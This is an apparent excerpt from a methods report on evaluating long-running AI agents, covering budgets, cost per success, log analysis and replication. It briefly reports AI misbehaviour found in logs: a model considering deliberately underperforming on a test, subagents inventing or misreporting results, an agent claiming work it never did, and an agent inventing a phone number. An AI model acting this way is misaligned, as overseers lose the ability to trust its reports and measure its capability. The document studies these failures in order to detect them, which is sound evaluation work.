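Whether the agent knows its budget also matters. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents that attack and defend computer systems, the evaluators capped the dollars spent on each run but did not tell the agents about the cap. Because the agents could not plan around it, the evaluators can use an agent's progress after the first $1, $5 or $10 of a long run as a fair estimate of what it would achieve with that smaller budget.

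The CRUX logs don't show how an agent would have performed on a smaller budget. An agent that knows it has $3,000 and six days may spend the first day reading, so cutting its log off at $300 would make it look incompetent, when with only $300 it would presumably have started sooner. Hiding the budget gives a cleaner curve of performance against spending but doesn't test whether the agent can plan around a budget. An evaluator who wants both has to run the task again with a smaller disclosed budget.

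### Cost per success

When there are several attempts, the simplest way to combine cost and capability is to divide the total cost, including failed attempts, by the number of successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits this measure to Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting its inverse, success per dollar.

Cost per success tends to fall and then rise as the budget grows. With a very small budget almost every attempt fails, so the few successes are expensive. With a very large one, hopeless attempts run on for longer before they stop. These invented figures for 20 attempts at one task show the pattern:

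| Illustration: cap per attempt | Total spent | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $100 | 1 | $100 |
| $20 | $360 | 8 | $45 |
| $80 | $1,020 | 10 | $102 |

AISI and Irregular found this shape in their own data and suggest setting the budget near the lowest point. That is good advice for someone who wants results cheaply, but it could be a mistake for an early warning, because in the illustration two of the ten successes appear only at the $80 cap. Similarly, about 8% of the tasks in AISI's own tests became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do should set the budget past the cheapest point and report both figures.

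Cost per success is not a useful measure when there are very few attempts. The App Store run gives a figure of $991, but this is based on one attempt, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent would fail. The research-paper runs had no successes, so their cost per success is undefined. An accurate report would instead give the amount spent without a success, which was about $5,250 in model credit across the three runs, plus the cost of GPUs and pilots.

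### Choosing when to stop

Long tasks can need far larger budgets than benchmarks usually allow. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that many software benchmarks stop an agent after it spends $1 to $10 on a task. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and its version must match the original's output exactly. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help. As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best solve rate on the benchmark, at 56%.

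In the published MirrorCode study, most attempts had a budget of 1 billion tokens and no time limit. Epoch AI warns that scores on its public leaderboard are not directly comparable with the study's, partly because the budgets differ and partly because the leaderboard covers 15 of the 25 programs.

A large bill can still be reasonable. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, highlights a MirrorCode task that Opus 4.7 solved in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR think the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost between $4,000 and $34,000 at $50 an hour and 40 hours a week. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes the general point that bills can rise because agents now take on larger jobs, or because they use more computing relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only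 the second makes the agent less worthwhile to use. A report can separate the two by giving an estimate of the human cost next to the agent's.

The cost of paying a person to do the same task can also serve as a limit. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by joelbkr of METR, suggests letting an agent spend until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would. The second limit suits a company deciding whether to use an agent, but it works less well for early warning, because prices fall and an agent that costs more than a person today may be cheap in a year.

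Waiting for performance to level off can be very expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Performance may never level off within any affordable budget. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the smallest budgets at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks, and on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

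Evaluators need to update the limit as models improve, because one that was generous for last year's model may stop a newer one while it is still making progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that the largest budget a model can use productively has grown over time.

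For a single open-world run, a staged budget is a reasonable compromise. The evaluator sets a first limit from the estimated human cost and the dry runs, and decides in advance what progress would justify an extension, such as reaching a new milestone while spending the last quarter of the budget. If the agent is still advancing when it reaches the limit, the evaluator adds a fixed amount and records the extension. If the agent has stalled with money left, the evaluator can end the run and report the unspent amount. Under this rule, the Codex agent might have received an extension, because it was just starting to scale up its best idea when the money ran out. The OpenClaw agents, whose drafts were repeatedly rejected, probably would not have.

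## Keeping, analysing and releasing the agent's logs

Evaluators could tell only from the logs, not from the outcome, that the App Store agent had cut its own running costs and invented a phone number. But they can analyse only what the set-up saved, and much of the rest is lost when the run ends.

### What to save during the run

In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into what the agent received, what it did and what it handed in. The first part is easy to neglect because the evaluator, the scaffold and the model's developer may each add instructions. Without the exact text of those instructions, a reader who sees the agent do something odd can't tell whether it broke a rule. The third part also includes the grader's instructions and decision.

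| Record | When to save it | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, scaffold settings and software versions | At the start and at every change | Whether the agent broke a rule |
| Actions and full tool results, including errors | At every step | Whether the agent did what it claimed |
| Available reasoning, marked as full, summarised or missing | At every step | Why the agent chose an action |
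| Screenshots | Around each on-screen action | What the agent could see |
| Subagents' instructions, messages and results | At every hand-over | Which agent introduced an error |
| Budget readings | At fixed intervals and whenever the agent looks | Whether the agent knew what it had left |
| File history | At every change | What the agent drafted and threw away |
| Messages from people | As they arrive | How much help the agent had |

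Full tool results matter because agents sometimes describe work they never did. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to agents built on three OpenAI models. The agent using o3-mini sometimes reported running code or gathering data when it had not. An evaluator can catch this by looking for the matching tool call. Error messages are also worth keeping. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed this only later.

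Reasoning is harder to get. Chen and colleagues note that leading developers now release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw text. In one case cited by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a capability test, then answered honestly. Its answers were no different from those of a model that had never considered doing badly, and a summary could easily have left that thought out. An evaluator who has only summaries needs to say so, and can't conclude that the agent had no such thoughts because the summaries don't mention them.

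All of the logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them, since an agent with administrator rights could overwrite them by accident. The original text must also be kept when the scaffold compacts a long conversation, replacing the older part with a summary so that the conversation fits in the model's context window.

### A procedure for the analysis

Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps, mainly for large collections of logs, and their example uses 1,247 transcripts. An open-world evaluator may have a single, very long transcript, so the version below samples stretches of a run instead of whole transcripts.

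1. **Purpose.** Write down the question, such as why the agent stopped early.
2. **Database.** Put the records into one searchable format with consistent times and labels, and filter out personal data. Dubois and colleagues also remove incomplete runs, but here an abandoned attempt is part of the result and has to stay.
3. **Exploration.** Read the beginning and end, some random stretches, and the surroundings of errors, restarts and suspiciously quick successes.
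4. **Refined question.** Turn the general question into signs that a reader can recognise, such as "the agent declares the work finished while its reviewer still rejects it".
5. **Scanner.** Build an automated reader for those signs. It can be a text search or a language model with written definitions and examples.
6. **Validation.** Have people label a sample without seeing the scanner's answers, then compare.
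7. **Use.** Report how often each sign appeared, how often the scanner was wrong, and which passages support the conclusion.

The worked example shows why a text search is rarely enough. Dubois and colleagues saw surprisingly low scores on a set of hacking exercises, read the transcripts, and found that some models were refusing to do the exercises. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways and some wander off the task. The researchers then had a language model sort each transcript into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. At first, this model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript, so they had to make its role clearer in the prompt.

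They checked the scanner against 400 labelled samples. On whether a model had refused, it scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. It was right 99% of the time on the four categories. These scores are high, but the researcher who labelled the samples was also working on the scanner. The team then used the errors to improve a definition and tested the scanner on the same samples again, which tends to inflate the second result. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a final check on examples not used for tuning. The write-up also names GPT-5 as the scanner but then gives a result for Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model the score belongs to.

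Which scanner errors matter most depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. When checking whether an agent ever deleted a database, false alarms matter little because a person can dismiss them quickly, but a missed case could be disastrous, so the evaluator needs to check a sample of the passages the scanner did not flag. Both kinds of error distort an estimate of how often the agent changed its plan.

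A checklist is simpler for rules that the evaluator knows in advance. Gritta and colleagues wrote 133 yes-or-no questions about how an agent ought to work through 20 research tasks, such as whether it used a search tool at a given point. A language model that could see the whole run, including tool calls, agreed with human annotators on 94% to 99% of the answers. Following the procedure and getting the right answer are separate things to measure. On one task, the agent that followed the procedure best, scoring 97 out of 100, got the final answer wrong, while an agent that scored 84 got it right. A checklist for the research-paper runs could have included "Did the paper stay within nine pages?" and "Did the agent use its paid review?"

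### Findings from the research-paper runs

The CRUX team spent a hundred-odd hours reading the logs, and most of its explanation for why the papers failed came from that reading. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes.

| Failure mode | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment about what makes research publishable | The agents relied on small, synthetic or hand-picked data, and gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers |
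| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviewers attacked the basis of a finding, the agents added caveats and narrowed the claim |
| Poor backtracking | They reran experiments but never restarted the project, though they could have given a subagent a clean start |
| Poor awareness of resources | They checked their budgets often and still finished with money and time to spare |
| Instruction drift | They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on and later ignored them; one never used its paid review |

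The last two are the easiest for an outsider to confirm, because the budget and the rules are on record. The first three need more interpretation and overlap a good deal. An agent that adds a caveat instead of starting again might lack other ideas, or it might have them but misjudge how bad its current one is. The behaviour is well documented, but its cause is unclear, and the paper's co-authors disagree about it. Some attribute the behaviour to faulty reasoning or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent became stuck in its first view of the problem.

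The team also read the agents' code and the raw calls to the model to look for hidden or misrepresented results. They found no sign that either agent had distorted a result to make its paper more convincing. Besides the access token saved in a code repository, they found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check its subagents, caught all five before they reached the final paper.

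That is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the main agent catches every false report. Its corrections are easy to spot in the log, but to notice a false report that it accepted, a reader would have to compare the subagent's claim with its actual output. To estimate the share of false reports that the main agent catches, someone would need to check a random sample of subagent reports against the files and tool results behind them.

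### What log readers miss

Kapoor and colleagues warn that no single analysis of a long run's log is sure to find everything of interest. These logs can be too long for a person to read in full. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, a person reads roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so 2 million tokens would take 100 hours and 100 million would take 5,000.

Random sampling reliably finds common behaviour but often misses rare events. If a behaviour appears in 5% of stretches in a log, a random sample of 60 stretches has less than a 5% chance of missing it. But a reader who samples 15% of a log has an 85% chance of missing something that happened once, such as saving a token in the wrong place. A text search for strings that look like passwords is a far better way to find a misplaced token.

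Using a language model to read the rest introduces its own errors, and a second model used to check the first can make errors too. Kirgis and colleagues take seriously the objection that this leads to an endless regress. They answer that recognising one behaviour in a short passage is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still read transcripts reasonably well. This is convincing for short passages and explicit signs. However, Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how fast a scanner's reliability falls as transcripts get longer, and they note that scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. Asking the scanner to cite the passage makes such errors easier to spot.

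People also tend to find what they expect. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have more readily noticed failures that fitted their expectations. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, a view that the agents' failure supports. But they also reported findings from the logs that most of their collaborators had not predicted, such as the absence of selective reporting. They used AI to help read the logs and say they verified its output, though a measured error rate would be more informative.

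A second reader who starts from different assumptions is a good safeguard. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the 50 tasks in the airline customer-service benchmark, then discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults. The agreement between the two analyses is better evidence of those faults than either analysis alone.

### A second analysis with Transect

The UK AI Security Institute and the software group Meridian Labs have since tried a more systematic reading of one of the CRUX logs. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that aligns the agent's activities, token use, subagents, compactions and messages from people on a single timeline of a long run. Each label links to the passage it came from.

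The case study is a run on the data-shift question. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in 79 subagents. Simple programs extracted the recorded events, and Claude Opus 4.7 classified the activities. It read each of the main agent's 580 outputs, with up to three outputs on either side for context, and chose one label from a fixed list of research activities such as "Debugging" or "Writing up". It labelled each output five times, and the most frequent label was final. All five labels agreed for about 82% of the outputs.

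Several results stand out:

- Only two of the 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising", against 56 for "Reflecting". "Analysis design" never appeared.
- Writing the paper and reviewing it took about 10.7 million of 14.5 million tokens of new work, or roughly three-quarters. Developing ideas for a solution took about 22,000.
- The agent received 57 messages from the human operator, mostly early on and mostly to sort out permissions.
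- Of the 46 references in the agent's paper, 18 had no match in any of three publication databases, compared with 4 of 69 in the human authors' paper.

The count of two hypotheses may understate how often the agent hypothesised. Each output could have only one label, so an idea that came up while the agent was interpreting a result would count as interpretation. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, and both times it was hypothesising, it delegated the work to a subagent. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The token shares have a similar weakness, because having an idea takes far less text than repeatedly reviewing a long paper. Still, the pattern fits the earlier finding that the agents spent their effort polishing a weak result.

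Agreement between the five passes shows that the labels are repeatable, but the same model could make the same mistake five times. Nobody compared the labels with independent human ones. According to the paper, the judge was also the same model as the agent, and Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs when grading. This bias matters less when the judge labels an activity than when it rates the activity's quality, but a second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

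The timeline can also make coincidences look like causes. A new phase of work began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages, but this isn't good evidence that people were steering the agent, because new phases were frequent. The run had 129 of them, or one every four or five outputs. If they had been evenly spread, a message sent at random would have been followed by one within three steps at least half the time. Pilditch and colleagues rightly present the 18 cases as coincidences and not as effects.

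Gaps in the original logs limited what the tool could do. It found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, two-thirds of them in the paper's folder, but the purpose was unclear in 558. Pilditch and colleagues think that recording file versions, the contents each agent read and the results subagents returned would have helped. It is also impossible to tell from the logs whether an agent used what it read.

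It is unclear which run this was. Pilditch and colleagues name the agent's model as Opus 4.7 and count 46 references, whereas Kirgis and colleagues report Opus 4.8 and 36 references for their data-shift paper. The case study may have used an earlier run, or one of the papers may contain errors. If the 57 messages belong to the main run, the published list of three interventions omits a great deal of contact between people and the agent, even if most of it was logistical. Giving every run a permanent identifier, and quoting it in every later analysis, would make clear which run was analysed.

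Anyone repeating such an analysis needs the source logs, label definitions, judge's settings and answers, and software versions. The choice of run must also be explicit. When a task has several attempts and the user doesn't pick one, Transect selects the earliest successful attempt, so a careless user could study only a success.

### Redacting and publishing the logs

Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of the App Store run. Before such a release, the evaluator has to remove secrets and personal data. An agent with its own email and developer accounts will have handled passwords, keys and messages from people who never agreed to appear in a public dataset. Text searches find many of these, but someone also has to check the screenshots, where a password may appear only as an image.

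If a release includes the file history, a secret deleted from the latest version of a file will still appear in earlier versions. The safest approach is to cancel every key and password the agent used and also redact them. Each secret should have its own placeholder, used wherever that secret occurs. Readers of the App Store logs could then still see that the key the agent found after losing its credentials was one it had used before. The evaluator should also report how many items they removed, and of what kinds, so that readers can judge how much is missing.

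Researchers sometimes have to delay releasing logs. Kirgis and colleagues released their expert reviews, survey answers, code repositories and logs, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the study whose human-written counterpart was still unpublished. The personas paper had come out by then, so the missing logs were those of the data-shift run. Withholding them was fair to the human authors, whose ideas the logs might have revealed, but it meant readers could not check the run that received the harsher verdict, including the claim that the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours.

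Controlled access is a compromise between publishing logs and withholding them. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising logs and opening them to independent evaluators when developers worry about privacy, trade secrets or leaked test answers. The Transect study had a similar arrangement, since the CRUX team supplied its data, but it was hardly an independent check because Pilditch and Voudouris co-authored both it and the research-paper study. Controlled access works as scrutiny only if some of the people given access had no part in the original work.

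Publishing the logs also affects later tests. A full log of a successful run is close to a set of instructions for the task, so a later agent that finds it online could succeed by following it. Evaluators can delay the release or change the task. Changing the task is easier for research questions, because new unpublished papers keep appearing. Evaluators can also search the later agent's browsing record for visits to the published logs, but this won't show whether the model was trained on them.

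## Handling runs that cannot be repeated exactly

Nobody can repeat the App Store evaluation under the same conditions, because Apple's rules, the scaffold and the web keep changing. An agent may also take a different route even under identical conditions. Other people can still check such a result in several ways, each of which needs different records from the evaluator.

### Repetition, replication and re-analysis

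| Check | What someone does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the same agent on the same task again | How often the result occurs | Whether it depends on that model, scaffold or team |
| Replication | Asks the same question with another agent, scaffold or team | Whether the finding holds outside the original set-up | Why the results differ, if several things changed |
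| Re-analysis | Checks the conclusions against the released logs | Whether the report describes the run correctly | Whether another run would go the same way |

Kapoor and colleagues use "replicability" to mean re-analysis. They accept that publishing logs doesn't make a run reproducible, but it lets outsiders verify the analysis and add their own. In most sciences, replicating a result means finding it again in new data, so a report that calls its result replicable should say whether anyone has rerun the agent.

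Re-analysis usually takes fewer resources than other checks, and it catches real mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) thank four readers for spotting an error in how an earlier draft calculated one of its measures. A reader can find an error like that without running an agent. But re-analysis can't show whether a result was due to luck. If the agent's app happened to reach a lenient reviewer at Apple, the logs would be accurate but the result would still be unrepresentative.

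Neither CRUX evaluation includes an exact repetition. The App Store rehearsals stopped before submission, and the pilots on the two research questions ran with the model's reasoning switched off. The best evidence on how much results vary between attempts therefore comes from benchmarks, where another attempt may cost a dollar or less.

### How much identical attempts differ

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. It ran the models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each combination. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar test, MacAgentBench, with 676 tasks in Apple's desktop software and four attempts at each. In the table, a mixed result means some attempts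 at a task succeeded and others failed.

| Agent | Attempts | At least one success | All successes | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, the best model on ShellBench | 3 | 75.1% | 48.8% | 26.3% |
| Average of all ShellBench combinations | 3 | 61.2% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| Best set-up on MacAgentBench | 4 | 85.2% | 58.6% | 26.6% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, but it succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. On about a quarter of the tasks, an evaluator who ran it once could have reported either a success or a failure.

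The figures also show how well one result predicts the next. The averages imply that Astra succeeded exactly twice in about 14.8% of cases and exactly once in about 11.5%. After one success, another attempt at the same task therefore succeeded about 86% of the time, and after one failure, about 23% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for Astra, both figures would have been 62.5%. A single run is thus quite informative about that task, but roughly one success in seven would have been followed by a failure on a second attempt.

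Some of this variation comes from the grader. Koc and colleagues used a language model to judge 90 of the 100 tasks. When the model judged 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. MacAgentBench avoids this problem by using a fixed script to inspect the machine's final state, but its results were mixed about as often.

Much of the variation between attempts at a single task averages out in a whole-benchmark score. In ShellBench, the standard deviation of the overall score between attempts was typically only 2 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky results on 100 tasks largely cancel out. An open-world evaluation with one task has no other results to offset a lucky or unlucky one. ShellBench runs also last only a few minutes. A run of several days has many more points at which the agent could take a different direction, although it also gives the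 agent more time to recover from a bad one.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one that simulates airline customer service. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The average over all tasks was low for every model.

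The agents took similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their token and compute use varied widely, especially on the assistant tasks. The App Store run cost $991, so a second attempt might have cost quite a different amount. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Across two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, so a new model may be able to do a task its predecessor could not and still be nearly as erratic.

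### Sources of variation

| Source | Record or freeze | Beyond the evaluator's control |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the model | Sampling and reasoning settings; every attempt | Rounding differences and server load |
| Model updates and retirements | Exact version, provider and dates; the model's files, if public | Whether the developer changes or withdraws a closed model |
| Scaffold version | Release, settings, prompts and skills, saved as a working copy | Any parts that run on a vendor's servers |
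| Websites and rules | Dated copies of the pages and policies that matter | The platform's next change |
| Human reviewers | The grading form, the reviews and the work itself | Who reviews next time, and how strictly |
| A growing internet | The agent's browsing; a search for existing solutions on the start date | New hints online, and what newer models learned in training |

**Sampling.** A language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could and still got different results when they repeated runs. They attribute this to the hardware. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. One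 changed token early in a run can then alter everything that follows. Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature.

**Model updates.** A developer can change the model behind a name without announcing it, and can later withdraw the model. A dated version name is safer than a label such as "latest". An evaluator can also give the model a few short, fixed tasks before and after a long run, which might reveal a large change but not a subtle one. Evaluators can store a model with public weights, but results can still depend on which company serves it. Koc and colleagues left out one pairing of model and scaffold because the standard form of the Hermes scaffold could not guarantee that requests for a DeepSeek model went to DeepSeek itself.

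Small differences between scaffolds can decide a result. ShellBench's restaurant task required the agent to name the files that supported its choice. GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely on this requirement in eight of nine attempts in Codex, but in one of nine in OpenClaw. Ready-made instructions for common jobs, or recipes, matter too. Help Net Security reports that on the MacAgentBench tasks for which OpenClaw had a recipe, Claude in OpenClaw solved 89.4%, while a plain agent working from screenshots solved 55.9%. On tasks without a recipe, OpenClaw's advantage disappeared. If a later release included a recipe for App Store submissions, the same model might do much better at them. Koc and colleagues set a good example by listing each scaffold's release and exact code version, and the dates of the runs.

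**Websites and rules.** Changes in outside software affect even benchmarks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in a command-line benchmark, some of them needed because outside software had changed since the benchmark's release. A closed test can avoid much of this problem. In *WildClawBench*, every task runs in its own container, a packaged copy of the software and data. The App Store run could not hold Apple's review process constant in this way. Kapoor and colleagues note that Apple's reviews seem to have slowed, possibly because coding agents are producing more apps. The run's cost depended largely on the length of the review queue. If the agent cut its spending after about eight hours, as the published totals suggest, waiting two days instead of ten would have cost about $400 instead of $975.

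**Human reviewers.** According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in review scores in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees was subjective. Keeping the finished paper lets another expert grade it without rerunning the agent, and the CRUX team has invited other specialists to do this. A second grade would show whether a low score came from a harsh grader or a poor paper, but not whether the agent would write a better paper next time.

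Kapoor and colleagues conclude that an evaluation repeated a year later is not comparable with the original, because agents can find more information online by then. The human researchers' paper on the personas question is already public, so a new agent could find it. Even without that paper, a new agent could find some help with the data-shift question. The evaluation's appendix includes the full question, and in a published review Nguyen explains which of the model's internal signals don't work and names the existing methods that the agent's test resembled. A new agent that read the review could avoid the earlier agent's main mistakes.

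### The robustness check with Codex

Kirgis and colleagues later used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to replicate their own run on the data-shift question. They kept the limits on time and money and nearly all of the instructions.

| Finding | Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Recurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Too small to support the conclusions | Too small again | Yes |
| Contribution | No new detection method | Nothing novel | Yes |
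| The agent's self-review of its drafts | Never an acceptance | Rejections | Yes |
| Honesty about results | Reported a negative finding | Registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding | Yes |
| Presentation | Over the page limit | Badly formatted figures, no appendices | In a different form |
| Use of the budget | Left most of the money | Ran out of money early | In a different form |
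| Exploration | Dropped six approaches within 14 hours | Spent most of its time on different hypotheses | Apparently not |
| Data | Almost entirely artificial shifts | A dataset with a real shift | No |

According to the abstract, the check "reproduced these failures", but the section on the check has the narrower wording "many of the same failure modes", which is closer to the evidence. Both agents managed their budgets badly, but in opposite ways, and the Codex agent's long search for hypotheses doesn't look like the early commitment seen in OpenClaw. The published expert reviews cover only the two OpenClaw papers, so there are no published grades for the Codex agent to compare with theirs.

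The change in data is the most interesting difference. In his review of the OpenClaw paper, Nguyen points out that its recommended detector scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real data therefore shows more accurately whether a detector works. More tests on real data probably would not have changed the paper's outcome, since Nguyen wrote that they would not raise his score without a new method.

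This experiment can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol has better judgment about data than Opus 4.8. Two models and two scaffolds make four possible pairings, and the team ran only two of them. The difference between those runs combines the effects of the model and the scaffold with any effect of how well they suit each other. The runs also differed in their reasoning settings, in how the agent received its instructions and in the loop that restarted the Codex agent when it stopped early. Each agent made its choice only once, so luck could also account for the difference.

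The missing pairings are now technically possible, since Koc and colleagues ran Claude models in Codex and OpenAI models in Anthropic's Claude Code. They also found that the fit between model and scaffold can matter, with GPT-6.1 Sol scoring 53.2% in Claude Code and between 62.6% and 64.7% in the other four scaffolds. Testing all four pairings on the data-shift question would still require several runs of each. Even then, a difference between scaffolds would not show which part of the scaffold caused it, because the prompt, tools and software all change together.

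Kirgis and colleagues refined the OpenClaw set-up over several rounds but did not give the Codex set-up the same attention. The Codex agent's failure is therefore weaker evidence about the best that GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The agent's use of real data is also harder to attribute to extra tuning, although the shared instructions may have included some lessons from the earlier rounds.

Changing many things at once is less of a problem for findings that recurred across runs. If the experiments were too small with both models and both scaffolds, neither OpenClaw's crashes nor a quirk of Opus 4.8 probably fully explains why. The cause could still be something the runs shared, such as the question, the instructions, the requirement to submit a paper or the team reading the logs. A group with different expectations could better test whether the team's reading of the logs affected the findings. Kirgis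 and colleagues say they welcome adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together.

### The same design with new questions

Repeating an open-world task exactly may not be desirable once its answer is public. Evaluators can instead keep the design and change the question. Kirgis and colleagues call their shadow evaluations repeatable in this sense, and they plan to use more papers and newer models.

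For the results to be comparable, the evaluators need to use the same rules for choosing papers, budget, general instructions, permitted help and review form in each run. The App Store run could be repeated in the same way, with a different simple app but the same definition of success and rule for counting interventions. A second breathing app would be a worse choice because Apple might reject it as a copy.

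New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. If an agent in 2027 earns a weak accept, it may be a better researcher than earlier agents, or it may have had an easier question or a more lenient grader. Evaluators can reduce this doubt by giving an older agent the new question at the same time. They can also ask the new grader to score one of the older papers, without saying which agent wrote which paper. Using several questions per round would help most, but it would multiply the experts' work.

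Kirgis and colleagues mention a concurrent natural science study by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in which experts also compared agents' papers with human originals. Unlike in their own study, the originals were already published and the graders had not written them. Because the originals were published, the agents might have found or remembered the answers, so a higher success rate in that study would not show that agents are better at natural science than at AI research.

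### Ranking agents and comparing years

Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one attempt. Despite this large difference in ability, the better agent will come out ahead in only 36% of such comparisons. The worse agent will come out ahead in 16%, and the rest will be ties.

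Leading agents' scores are often much closer than that. On ShellBench, the top three models were within 1.1 percentage points of one another after 4,500 attempts each, and their order depended on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi scaffold and lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. On MacAgentBench's plain set-up, GPT-5.4 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but Help Net Security reports that scaffold support reversed the order.

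Scoring rules also affect rankings. OpenClaw, which several of the ShellBench researchers help to maintain, came first among the scaffolds by a hundredth of a point. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same work without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. An open-world evaluation with one run per agent cannot settle differences this small. It can still compare what the agents did, such as whether they used real data, as long as nobody presents that behavior as a fixed trait of the model.

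Comparisons across years are also difficult because the task itself changes. Running an old agent alongside the new one can provide a reference point. If a stored model with public weights failed in 2026 and succeeds in 2027 in the same scaffold, its ability has not changed, so either the task has become easier, perhaps because solutions are now online, or the model got lucky. Repeated attempts would help distinguish these explanations. Closed models are less useful as reference points because their developers may withdraw them.

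Without such a reference, a success in 2027 after a failure in 2026 shows only that an agent can do the task under 2027 conditions. That may be all an app store preparing for spam needs to know, since the spammers will have the same models, scaffolds and online guides. But a forecaster can't determine from two runs a year apart how fast the models themselves are improving.

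## What a single run can and cannot show

A run that nobody can repeat can still support firm conclusions if they stay close to what happened. The risk of error grows when a report generalizes from one agent's work to what agents in general can do, or to what an industry should expect.

### Five claims, from narrow to broad

Each claim in this table usually needs more evidence than the one above it.

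| Claim | Extra evidence it needs | What the App Store run offers |
|---|---|---|
| This system did this once, under these conditions | The result, the logs and a record of human help | All of it |
| It can do this | Signs in the logs that the agent's own work, and not help or a copied solution, produced the result | Most of it |
| It does this reliably | Many similar attempts, all of them reported | One attempt |
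| It can do tasks of this kind | Varied tasks from a class defined beforehand, including awkward ones | One simple app and no rejection |
| Society should expect a certain effect | Who would use the ability, what they would gain, and how others would respond | Costs, but little else |

Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that a result at one level may not carry over to another. For example, an agent may do well in the lab but be of limited use in a particular job. They cite a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer on tasks when they used AI tools, although people had expected them to be faster. The trial dates from 2025 and provides little evidence about current tools, but it shows why a claim about society needs evidence from outside the lab.

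A broad claim doesn't always depend on every narrower one. For example, an agent can be useful for spam without being reliable. If each attempt to build and submit an app costs $25, as in the App Store run, a published app costs about $500 at a 5% success rate and $50 at a 50% success rate. Spammers could profit at either rate if the apps earn enough.

### The arithmetic of one or two attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the smallest value at which a single attempt would succeed at least 5% of the time, which is 0.05. At this confidence level, the App Store success rules out only success rates below 5%.

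Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)². The upper bound is the largest p at which this would still happen at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)² = 0.05, so 1 − p ≈ 0.224 and p ≈ 0.776

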